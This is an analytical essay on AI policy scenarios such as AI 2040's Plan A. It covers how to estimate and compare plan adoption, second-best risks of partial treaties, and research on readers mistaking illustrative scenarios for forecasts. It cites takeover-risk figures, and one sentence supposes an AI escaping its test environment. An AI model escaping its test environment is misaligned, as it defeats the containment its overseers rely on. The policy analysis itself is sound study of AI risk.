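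The standard reply to such arguments comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2016 called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove Silver wrong, since 2% events sometimes happen, but Yudkowsky objected to the method. People who use it tend to underestimate how much success at earlier steps raises the probability of later ones, leave out routes that avoid a step, and avoid probabilities close to 100%. As a result, each added step lowers the estimate, even if it isn't a real obstacle.

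Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is sound if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps. Suppose Plan A needs four things: the president makes an offer, Congress funds it, China accepts, and inspectors can verify compliance. Each has an 80% chance if there has been a serious AI accident and a 30% chance otherwise, and the chance of an accident is 30%. (These numbers are also invented.) Averaged over both cases, each step has a 45% chance, and multiplying four of those gives 4%. The correct answer is 0.30 × 0.8⁴ + 0.70 × 0.3⁴, or about 13%.

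The shorter calculation is wrong because it leaves out how each success changes the probability of the next. If the president has made an offer, an accident has probably happened, so Congress is more likely to pay. A careful forecaster would put the four steps at 45%, 57%, 68% and 75%, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, and these multiply to the right answer. Few people would give estimates that rise so steeply, because each step seems difficult on its own.

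Steps that look necessary often have alternatives, too, and leaving those out makes the estimate too low. A forecast that requires an act of Congress omits a deal that begins with the president's existing powers, and one that starts with China omits a domestic law that China later copies. Listing too few steps makes the estimate too high, because a vague step like "the powers reach an agreement" hides the obstacles to an agreement. One check is to estimate the total probability directly, estimate it again by steps, and investigate if the two answers differ by more than a factor of two or three.

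The 2023 forecast put the chance of cheap AI in nearly every kind of work by 2043 below 1%. That definition is demanding, since it includes physical work, but the estimate still looks far too confident if a later guess by Kokotajlo is even roughly right. Hamamoto reports that in September 2026, Kokotajlo guessed there was about a 50% chance of AI automating all of AI research by the end of 2028, more than a decade before the forecast's deadline.

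### How much a recommendation can change

The adoption probability doesn't settle whether to recommend a plan. An author should care about the difference the recommendation makes:

benefit of recommending = rise in adoption it causes × risk the plan removes

The second factor is the causal estimate, meaning how far the author can shift the probability that a plan is adopted. This matters more than the current probability. Advocacy can add at most ten percentage points to a plan with a 90% chance of adoption. A plan with a 5% chance could gain more, but it may also stay at 5% whatever the author recommends.

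A tiny increase in the probability that a plan is adopted can justify a lot of work when the stakes are high enough. If *AI 2040* raised the adoption probability of Plan A by a tenth of a percentage point, and if the alternative in those worlds was a race, Lifland's figures imply a fall in takeover risk of 0.001 × 47 points, or about one chance in 2,000. That would be a very large benefit from about a year of work by a small team. But any author can make a project look worthwhile by multiplying an enormous harm by an unmeasured influence, so it is more useful to compare the project with what else the same people could have recommended.

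Congress could adopt any of several serious but more modest alternatives without China's agreement. On 5 August, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation, which Hamamoto summarises. One would have companies devote perhaps 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to transparent safety work. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that cutting the share of computing power spent on AI research from about half to roughly 10% would slow the race significantly.

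Plan C+ is a rough stand-in for such measures. By Lifland's figures, it lowers takeover risk by 20 percentage points compared with racing, and Plan A lowers it by 47. Suppose a year of advocacy could add one point to Plan A's chance of adoption or three points to Plan C+'s.

| | Plan A | Plan C+ |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in adoption from a year's advocacy (invented) | 1 point | 3 points |
| Takeover risk removed, compared with racing | 47 points | 20 points |
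| Fall in overall risk | 0.47 points | 0.60 points |

C+, the more modest plan, comes out ahead here, and would do so whenever the same effort raised its probability more than 2.35 times as much as Plan A's. Its lead would widen if advocacy for Plan A mostly converts people who would otherwise have backed C+, because Plan A's benefit would then drop from 47 points to 27. It would also widen if an American law makes a deal with China more likely, as Kokotajlo now believes, because part of Plan A's benefit should then be credited to C+. Since July, the team has moved towards starting with the law.

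An ambitious proposal can also make a modest one look moderate, or make the whole subject look absurd. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI policy, so an author shouldn't rely on either.

The comparison should also include the harm a plan would do if it turned out to be unnecessary. Zvi, who takes Plan A seriously, says carrying it out would be a very large mistake if superintelligence was never coming before 2050. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, isn't sure whether superintelligence is coming soon or AI will remain an ordinary technology. He proposes that both camps agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology could sign because they expect the triggers never to occur. Zvi likes the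 idea but doubts that anybody would keep such a promise, since developers have rushed past earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

### Advising people who may not follow through

In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe what is now a standard philosophical case about promises of this kind. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, and the best outcome is for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although he could. If he declines, someone else will write a decent review. The question is whether he should accept.

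Possibilists say the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he ought not to, because what he ought to do depends on what would actually happen, and if he accepted, the review would never be written. Their position has the odd consequence that he ought to accept and write the review, yet ought not to accept. They are content with this because the first judgement is based on comparing whole courses of action, while the second is about accepting when he won't go on to write the review.

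Possibilists have good reason to object that actualism lets people escape a duty by pointing to their own bad habits, since it gives a lazier professor fewer obligations. But actualists are also right that possibilism can recommend the act that brings about the worst result.

*AI 2040* has a possibilist tone. Larsen and colleagues guess that the heads of AI companies see themselves as the lesser evil in a race that would happen anyway. Larsen and colleagues accept that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but they want to advocate something "actually good", which they say can happen if enough people advocate it too. Kokotajlo made the same argument in Axios' *First look*, saying it is still good to "recommend what would actually be good" to an audience that probably won't listen.

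An actualist can accept much of this, because advice affects what people do. A forecast that Congress will ignore a plan is partly a forecast that nobody will argue for it well. The two schools disagree only if the advice would lead somebody to begin the plan and abandon it halfway.

The case fits governments less well than it fits the professor, because he is predicting his own behaviour. A president who signs a treaty in 2029 will have left office by early 2037 at the latest, and the hardest choices in Plan A come around then and afterwards. Later presidents will decide whether to keep the limits, and even a possibilist treats other people's choices as facts to predict, not as options. To justify signing, a president therefore has to argue that later presidents not only could but probably would keep the deal, or that the deal would do little harm if they didn't.

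Larsen and colleagues reportedly give the deal only about even odds of lasting ten years intact, so they can foresee the harm its collapse could do. Computing power would keep growing while the deal lasted. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much might make it ten times as fast. By that estimate, a race to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 could take about five weeks after a long deal broke down. A government that started Plan A, let the data centres multiply and then gave up could end up worse off than one that had never signed.

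### When half a plan is worse than none

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others is not generally desirable. A common textbook example is a monopoly whose factory pollutes a river. Breaking up a monopoly normally helps consumers, because competition lowers prices and increases output. But if nobody can tax or limit the pollution, more output also means a dirtier river, and the public may be better off leaving the monopoly alone.

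Plan A has four principles: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that reversibility is included because the other three alone, without self-destruct switches or something similar, would let computing power build up during a slowdown and fuel the next race. Transparency has a similar weakness. If companies publish their methods under a working limit on training, their rivals catch up to a safe level, but without that limit, publishing helps everyone race, including projects that nobody is watching. It would also let outsiders spot dangerous work sooner, so the net effect is uncertain but could be harmful.

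Plan B's failure is even easier to predict. Hamamoto notes that the authors worry a government could easily adopt the sabotage and skip the slowdown. The country would then still face the dangers of racing, along with an early escalation with China and a greater concentration of power at home.

In the comment quoted by Zvi, Greenblatt claims that Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, that nearby proposals still seem good, and that badly executed versions can develop into better ones. Second-best theory doesn't refute him, because it implies only that a partial plan may be worse than none. Each part has to be judged separately. Research on verification, chip tracking and more AI expertise in government are useful under almost any policy. The same isn't true of a large increase in data centres without switches, and publishing research without a limit on training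 is doubtful. Greenblatt's core is verification and very strong transparency, and while verification can safely stand alone, transparency may not.

Advocating Plan A can reduce expected risk even if it leads some governments to adopt unsound versions. Suppose advocacy raises the probability of full adoption by one percentage point and of sound partial adoption by two. Suppose also that full adoption removes 47 points of risk, a sound partial version removes 15, and an unsound version adds 15. Advocacy then increases risk overall only if it raises the probability of unsound adoption by more than (47 + 2 × 15) ÷ 15, or about five points. All of these inputs except the 47 are invented, and a critic can dispute them. The critic would have to argue that advocacy would lead governments to botch the plan about five times as often as to carry it out in full, or that botching it would be much more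 dangerous than assumed here.

An author can improve those odds by ranking the recommendations and saying which depend on others. For example, a report might say, "Our first choice is a verified deal with China. If you can't get one, slow American companies by law. Fund verification research whatever happens. Don't let companies build new data centres under a treaty unless each side can switch them off." This satisfies possibilists by putting the best plan first, while still giving actualists advice suited to the government as it is.

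### Why Soares prefers a shutdown

Plan S requires fewer things to go right at once. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and colleagues are sympathetic to it, think it might be better than Plan A, and grant that it would be harder for well-meaning but inexpert regulators to botch. They prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse, plausibly within a decade or so. By then, researchers would have learned less about aligning advanced AI because they would have had only older systems to study.

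In comments collected by Zvi, Soares says that the honest conclusion from alignment research will likely be that building superintelligence with anything like modern methods is hopeless, and that people probably won't listen. If he is right, Plan A's extra years of research would mostly produce false confidence.

Whether to recommend a shutdown over Plan A depends on Plan A's risk as well as the shutdown's chance of holding. Suppose a shutdown carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if it holds as long as needed and 65% if it collapses. If Plan A's risk is 28%, Lifland's figure for a takeover, the shutdown is the better choice only if its chance of holding is above 62%. Soares gives no number, but a risk of 60% is closer to the spirit of his view, and at that level an 8% chance of holding is enough. People who differ this much about alignment are unlikely to agree on a plan by debating whether treaties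 last.

Soares still thinks an attempt at Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal", because governments might switch to Plan S. For example, if Plan A would otherwise end in catastrophe 60% of the time, but in a quarter of those cases governments saw the danger and shut AI down safely, the risk would fall to 45%. Soares could then reasonably support the plan's first years, including its inspections and its pause on training, even though he expects the plan to fail. Larsen supports the same steps as preparation for building superintelligence in 2040.

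## How readers come to treat a described path as a prediction

The *AI 2040* team gives Plan A at most a 20% chance, but someone who has just finished the story may think it more likely than that, taking a hoped-for path for a likely one. Readers also make the reverse mistake and assume that an author wants what the author expects. Others treat a scenario meant only as an illustration as a forecast or a goal.

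| Error | Example | What an official might do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a hoped-for path as likely | Reading Plan A as a forecast that America and China will sign a deal | Wait for the deal instead of working for it |
| Taking a likely path as endorsed | Reading a forecast of an AI race as advice to race | Follow, or attack, advice that nobody gave |
| Taking an illustration as either | Reading a stress test as the expected future | Budget for a future that nobody predicted |

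No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these errors by giving people an AI scenario to read. The evidence comes from older experiments on judgement and from a few cases in which a large audience misread a scenario, or seemed to.

### Why a longer story can seem more probable

Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, yet people often judge a detailed event more probable than a plain one. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and tested it on forecasts of real events. Some subjects estimated the chance of an outcome in 1983, and others estimated the chance of that outcome together with a possible cause. The subjects were 245 students in Canada and 115 attendees of a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the attendees were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

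| Subjects | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption drops 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption drops 30%: 0.36% |

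The figures are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. An invasion and a break in relations together can't be more likely than a break in relations alone, yet the forecasters gave the combination more than three times the probability.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The experiment also can't show which group was closer to the truth. People who judged the flood alone may have forgotten about earthquakes, in which case the longer version reminded them of something real. Similarly, a minister who has never considered a deal with China might be right to think one more likely after reading *AI 2040*. But readers may raise their estimate of the whole sequence of events by more than is justified.

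Tversky and Kahneman thought the error arose because people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The first judgement then serves as an anchor for the second. Suppose a reader sees a 10% chance that a president offers China a deal and a 60% chance that China accepts if offered one. The chance of an accepted deal is 6%. But after several pages on why China would accept, the reader has 60% in mind and will probably adjust down to a figure well above 6%. A recommended path consists largely of conditional forecasts, so its readers encounter many such anchors.

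They also found that people tend to overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, compared with an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If a plan has 13 steps, each 95% likely given the earlier ones, it succeeds about 51% of the time. Failure is almost as likely, but none of the 13 ways to fail has more than a 5% chance. A scenario writer can therefore spend a chapter on the success and leave out the failures because each one seems too unlikely to include.

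Expertise did little to prevent the error. In the same paper, 103 internists ranked how likely patients with conditions such as a blood clot in the lung were to have various symptoms. When the list included an unusual symptom both alone and combined with a typical one, an average of 91% of the answers ranked the combination higher. The wording of a question mattered much more. Of 147 students who estimated percentages in a health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The error rate fell to 31% among students who first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% among those who estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% among those who did both.

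Critics have argued that many of these answers reflect how people usually understand words like "probable" and "and", and that the improvement with plain numbers supports this view. Misunderstanding can't explain everything, because 65% of 125 students also picked the less likely option when they bet real money on a die and the question never mentioned probability. The dispute matters less for scenario authors than for psychologists, because a reader who takes "probable" to mean "easy to believe" will still come away from a well-made story with too high an estimate.

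### What imagining a future does

In the flood and invasion tests, people judged an event described in one sentence. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had people imagine an outcome, which is closer to reading a scenario. Before the 1976 American election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

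In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won a championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. But their predictions of the team's season record showed no such effect. So an author shouldn't assume that a vivid story will change every estimate connected with it.

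Carroll also asked some students to explain why the imagined event had happened, but explaining it added nothing to the effect of imagining it. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily. If the same holds for AI scenarios, a scene in which inspectors walk through a Chinese data centre could raise a reader's estimate of the chance that China would admit them, even if the reader skips every argument for why it would.

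Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In an experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985), students read about a disease with either familiar symptoms, such as headaches, or strange ones that were hard to picture. Imagining the familiar symptoms raised students' estimates of their chance of catching the disease, but trying to imagine the strange ones lowered them. A scenario full of robot economies and talk of dividing up galaxies may therefore lower some readers' estimates of its likelihood, however carefully it is argued.

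Imagining an outcome can affect what people do as well as what they expect. Homeowners who pictured themselves enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. Someone who recommends a path may want this effect, and seeking it is honest as long as readers aren't misled about how likely the path is.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes longer exercises that he tested on experts. According to the economist Bryan Caplan in *Mind Wide Open*, Tetlock had political experts work through many possible scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should for mutually exclusive outcomes. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada totalled 158% on average. Dividing each probability by 1.58 would bring that total back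 to 100%, reducing a 40% estimate to about 25%.

The experts also raised their estimates of events that then didn't happen. "Foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, were the most affected when judging their own speciality. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. A policymaker's best-informed and most open-minded adviser may therefore be the one most affected by a detailed AI scenario.

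Tetlock's experts and Carroll's students knew they were working through hypothetical cases. A reader can understand that a story is not a prediction and still come away assigning a higher probability to what it describes. A clear label may keep readers from misreading the author's intentions without preventing this rise in probability. When Tetlock's research group later taught forecasters to build scenarios for a tournament, the course warned them against giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

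### Scenarios as advice to forecasters

Businesses often give their forecasters a story alongside the figures. Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) noted in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* that scenarios were popular for learning and strategy but that researchers had rarely studied them as a way to communicate forecasts.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* reports an experiment in which participants forecast demand for several products and then decided how to divide limited manufacturing capacity among them. Everyone saw past sales, and some also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario. Those who received the scenarios made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions.

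Participants appear to have focused on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure. If recent sales were above average, the optimistic story seemed more relevant. Having both scenarios therefore didn't give them a balanced view. Readers of AI scenarios may do something similar after striking news. A minister who reads *AI 2027* the week an AI escapes its test environment could easily give the race ending more weight than a single incident justifies.

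Showing two scenarios together may also create a contrast effect, in which people judge one thing differently because they have just seen its opposite. A worst case, for example, can look worse beside a best case. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) investigated this problem in two experiments. A forecaster who prints a grim default next to a happy recommended path should at least suspect that each will change how readers see the other.

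Studies of scenarios as advice have found that they can lead forecasters to understate how uncertain the future is, but can also make people more willing to accept a statistical model's forecast. Most of this research concerns routine business quantities, for which participants have a series of past values. Someone judging the prospects of an international AI treaty has no such series, so a scenario might influence them more, or they might trust it less.

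### Does wanting an outcome make it seem likelier?

A reader who hopes for a treaty may also overestimate its chances because of that hope. In 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win the presidency, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishful thinking could explain this pattern, but people may also back a candidate because they expect him to win, or the two groups may have known different facts.

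To settle whether wanting an outcome changes people's forecasts, an experimenter has to control which outcome they want. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, collected the experiments that did this and found only 17 reports, most of them about games of chance. In a typical experiment, people learn what share of a pack of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, then predict whether they will draw one.

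| What people gave | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no prediction in a game of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| A judgement of likelihood in a game of chance | 9 | 286 | About zero (0.01 standard deviations) |
| A judgement of likelihood in a more natural setting | 5 | 409 | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if 40% of people predict a card when it would lose them money, about 60% predict it when it would win them money. But when people judge how likely the card is, the effect almost disappears. Half the studies of likelihood in games of chance even found that people judged the outcomes they wanted to be slightly less likely.

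Windschitl and colleagues (2010) proposed that people often judge the chances realistically but lean toward the outcome they prefer when they have to guess. Later experiments with basketball games and endurance races support this account. People who preferred one contestant favored that side more strongly when asked to predict the winner than when asked which result was more likely, even though both questions had only two possible answers.

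The strongest contrary evidence comes from sport. Massey and colleagues (2011) collected predictions from American football fans in every week of the 2008 season and paid them for accuracy. The fans stayed too optimistic about their own teams through four months of results. They also cared much more about their teams than anyone does about a marked card. Supporters of an AI policy may resemble football fans more than card players, but nobody has measured whether they do.

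On this evidence, having read a vivid account of Plan A explains overestimating its chances better than wanting it to happen does. A survey that asks "Will America and China sign a deal?" would probably measure some hope as well as belief, and one that asks for a percentage should measure less hope. Krizan and Windschitl also left out cases in which people could influence the outcome, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so is more likely to win. Similarly, a president who wants a treaty can work toward one, and so has good reason to think it more likely than a president who doesn't want it.

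### Why a forecast can sound like a wish

Other experiments tested whether people infer from a forecast what the forecaster wants. At a Dutch university, 296 first-year students read about a legal expert who predicted the result of a coming referendum on a surveillance law. Some read that he expected voters to let the law stand, and others that he expected them to reject it. The first group rated how far he personally favoured the law at 5.76 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.64 in the second group. The first group also thought he was more right-wing, although neither group knew anything else about his politics.

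A second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, covered 28 kinds of forecast. On average, people thought that forecasters who expected an event wanted it more than forecasters who didn't expect it. The gap was largest for outcomes that some people like and others dislike, such as election results, and small or absent for outcomes on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the end of international terrorism. So few readers are likely to suspect that someone who forecasts human extinction wants it. A forecast that the US government will take over the leading AI company, or that America will refuse to slow down, is easier to mistake for approval.

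Even when a speaker's preference was stated openly, his forecast still influenced what people thought he wanted. In the third experiment, 192 people read about Jack, who supported a political party and approved of its programme. They rated how much he wanted the party to win the next election at 7.16 out of 9 when he called its chances very slim, and at 7.99 when he called them very good. They also thought he was less likely to vote for the party when he called its chances very slim.

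An author who recommends a treaty but gives it a 10% chance is in Jack's position. Allies may suspect a lack of commitment, which gives the author a reason to publish a higher number. The experiments show that people readily make this inference from a description of a sentence or two, but not how often they make it when reading a 25,000-word scenario. A scenario has room to explain why its author expects one thing and wants another. Still, some readers of *AI 2027* took its slowdown ending as a target, which suggests that some scenario readers do make the inference.

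### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The best-known case of people mistaking an illustration for a forecast comes from climate research. Around 2011, researchers published four representative concentration pathways, or RCPs, so that different climate models could start from the same inputs. The highest of the four is RCP8.5, whose number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre, from human influence on the atmosphere. Its developers assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy, and they didn't give it a probability.

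Many scientific papers and news articles called the RCP8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in a January 2020 *Nature* comment titled *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They wrote that RCP8.5 was originally a way to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Reaching it would take about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They thought the policies of the time would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with about 5°C in the worst case.

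"Business as usual" has the same ambiguity as "by default". It can mean a world with no climate policy, or a world that carries on roughly as it is, with its existing policies. RCP8.5 arguably fits the first meaning, but most readers would assume the second and so expect about two degrees more warming than Hausfather and Peters did.

Later in 2020, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended continued use of the pathway, arguing that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1% and remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land-use change, and that fossil fuel emissions were already lower than in RCP8.5. The two groups disagreed about whether the pathway was a good forecast over a few decades, a question its developers had not set out to answer.

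Scientific opinion has since moved closer to Hausfather and Peters's view. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said in 2021 that recent developments in energy had made such high emissions unlikely. The researchers designing scenarios for the next generation of climate models now consider that level implausible and have lowered their highest-emissions pathway.

The case shows that a technical audience can lose track of what a scenario is for, and that people can go on using a convenient name for years in a way the scenario's developers didn't intend. It doesn't show how many people were confused. Counting papers that use RCP8.5 would overstate the error, because a climate modeller may choose it for the good reason that strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Lower expected warming also doesn't prove that RCP8.5 was always implausible, since solar power became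 cheaper and new climate policies took effect after it was developed. Conditions may also change after an AI forecast is made.

### What the Citrini scenario did to share prices

A prominent disclaimer didn't prevent a similar controversy over AI. On 22 February 2026, the investment newsletter Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents replace so many office workers that unemployment passes 10%, consumer spending falls, and American shares lose more than a third of their value. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* states at the start that it is a scenario and not a prediction.

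The next day the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Shares in DoorDash and American Express, both of which do badly in the story, fell much further, and many news reports blamed the memo. Investors may have mistaken an illustration for a forecast.

The timing alone can't establish this. Investors were also reacting that Monday to new tariffs, which President Trump had announced after the Supreme Court struck down earlier ones. Anthropic had just promoted its AI as a way to modernise old COBOL software, and shares in IBM, which earns money from such systems, fell by about 13%. The memo is a more convincing explanation for the companies it named than for the whole market, because their shares fell further than the market did. A proper test would compare their shares hour by hour with those of similar companies the memo left out, and allow for other news about each company.

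Even if the memo did cause some of the selling, investors may not have thought its story was likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's shares would lose 60% of their value in such a crisis, and that reading the memo raises an investor's estimate of the crisis's probability from 2% to 12%. The shares are then worth about 6% less to that investor, who still thinks the crisis is very unlikely. Others may sell because they expect everyone else to. A fall in price can show that people acted on a scenario, but not whether they misread it or responded reasonably to a neglected risk.

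### What readers made of Plan A

The reception of Plan A gives more direct evidence, because people wrote down how they interpreted it. Axios reported on it first, under the headline *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Axios called Plan A a proposal and a "prescription", so its readers had little reason to think the authors expected the deal with China.

The article was less reliable about what the authors think will happen regardless. It said they believe people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. The authors prefer their plan to an indefinite halt because they expect a halt to collapse. The article turned this judgement about which agreements would last into a claim that superintelligence is inevitable.

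The reporter, Ashley Gold, summed up the prescription as "slow everything down", which Zvi considers technically correct but easy to misinterpret. For example, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked Larsen whether the best plan was still to "pause and let us figure out what to do". Larsen disagreed, saying that *AI 2040* recommends scaling quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and only then pausing. Tabarrok answered that the plan's number one recommendation is "Buy Time". Both descriptions have some basis in *AI 2040*, but a politician who heard only Tabarrok's would not know that the plan allows years of rapid progress before the pause.

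The date in the title is the detail most distorted by summary. Zvi predicted which five points people would discuss, and the last was that things would still happen very fast, with superintelligence by 2040. In the story, that date depends on a deal, and without one superintelligence arrives in 2030. A reader who remembers only "superintelligence by 2040" could easily think that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved back by more than a decade.

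Ngo's suggestion of removing the dates would prevent that mistake. Zvi replies that the first complaint would then be that the authors had avoided giving dates, and that people who stop at a headline were never going to engage with the content. The second point is less convincing when applied to policymakers, many of whom have to act on summaries.

Some readers seemed to take the hoped-for path as likely. One of them, Jonny Miller, wanted a Netflix-quality production of Plan A to give ordinary people "a heads-up of what is coming down the pike." Miller may have meant advanced AI in general rather than the treaty, and a single sentence on social media is too little to tell. Other readers understood the difference. One commenter called *AI 2027* a forecast but wrote of Plan A that "this is a wish-list", and complained only that the wishes were too fantastic.

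More commonly, readers rejected the recommendation because the path is unlikely. Of the ten main criticisms that Zvi lists, three are versions of this: America would never do it, China would never do it, and so many unlikely things never happen together. The authors largely agree that Plan A probably won't happen. So these critics have either mistaken it for a forecast or think it is too unlikely to be worth recommending. The second position is a real disagreement about how much advocacy can change. Zvi answers the first two criticisms with "Not with that attitude" and asks for an alternative. That is a fair reply to critics who treat politics as fixed, but it doesn't address those who have estimated the odds and would rather put the effort into a domestic law.

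Zvi put the criticisms in his own words and didn't count how many people made each. The people he quotes chose to comment publicly within days of publication, and several had helped with the project or knew its authors. Such a collection can show that a misreading occurs and what it looks like, but not how common it is. It also provides very little evidence about the legislative staff whom the authors most wanted to reach.

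### The experiment nobody has run

The closest recent experiments on AI measured what people worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. But the experiments used headlines rather than scenarios, and concern doesn't measure how probable readers think an outcome is. Someone can worry more about a disaster while correctly understanding that the writer thinks it unlikely.

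A direct test would give people a short AI scenario and randomly vary how it is described. One group would be told that the authors expect the events, another that the authors recommend them, and a third that the story is only an illustration. A fourth group would read the recommendation as a plain list, to separate the effect of the story from the effect of the ideas. All participants would then say how likely they believe the authors think the events are, how much they believe the authors want them, and how likely they themselves think the events are.

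The first two answers would show whether readers had misunderstood the authors, and the third whether the story had changed their own expectations. These problems need different remedies. If readers of a recommendation give the authors' probability correctly but their own is far higher than that of people who saw the list, a better label won't help them much. With about 360 readers in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misreading rates of 30% and 40%. Ideally, the readers would include some legislative staff, and researchers would question them all again a month later, when most will remember the plot better than the label.

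## Choosing labels and formats that keep the two apart

Nobody has tested which label works best on an AI scenario, so an author choosing one has to borrow from institutions with more practice. Energy agencies, central banks and intelligence services have long had to keep readers from confusing what they expect with what they want. They use different methods, and readers misunderstand each method in different ways.

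### Three sets of AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) both publish explorative AI scenarios. A third set, Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025), describes two futures up to 2035. In the Tool AI future, developers build powerful systems that assist people instead of acting on their own. The d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) future depends on many independent groups developing technology that protects people.

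| | Disclaimer | Probabilities | Where recommendations sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | "Not predictions" and "not a statement of policy" | None | The summary has advice on using the scenarios, but no AI policies |
| CFG | "Not predictive" | None | Outside the stories, in the full study and the press release |
| Foresight Institute | "Not predictions or endorsements" | None from the authors, some from outside forecasters | On the front page, as suggestions for different kinds of reader |

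All three disclaim prediction, but forecasts can appear near the disclaimer. In its key findings, GO-Science says AI systems will likely work more autonomously by 2030 and expects a few large companies to keep their hold on the most advanced AI. The foreword expresses the hope that departments will use the scenarios as a "shared baseline". An official could easily read "baseline" as what the government expects, although the foreword also states that it makes no predictions.

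Leaving out probabilities doesn't stop readers from supplying their own. GO-Science has two scenarios in which AI progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. An official who treats the five scenarios as equally likely gives take-off a 20% chance, while one who treats the three speeds as equally likely gives it 33%. Both figures come from counting scenarios, which isn't evidence about AI. When GO-Science built its original set in 2023, experts voted for the five scenarios they thought most diverse and informative, not the five most likely.

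CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that lead there. For every scenario, it projected how AI would score on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research on which 1 matches a strong reference solution. In Take-off, the scenario with an intelligence explosion, the score at the end of 2025 is 1.21, the same as the median forecast on Metaculus. Without likelihoods, readers of the stories had no way to know that the scenario that looks most like an outlier began, on this measure, where forecasters expected the real world to be.

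The Foresight Institute's disclaimer is the broadest of the three, but half of it is hard to believe. The institute denies endorsing either future, yet on its front page it calls them "desirable, realistic futures" and asks readers which one they would most want to help bring about. Future of Life Institute's *envisioning positive futures with technology* lists the project as exploring positive futures, which is how most people would take it. The authors, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, may mean only that they don't choose between the two, since the Foresight Institute also says it isn't prescribing a single preferred outcome. "We think both futures would be good and don't choose between them" would have been clearer. They do need a separate sentence for the 26 contributors they list, who may not agree with the reports at all.

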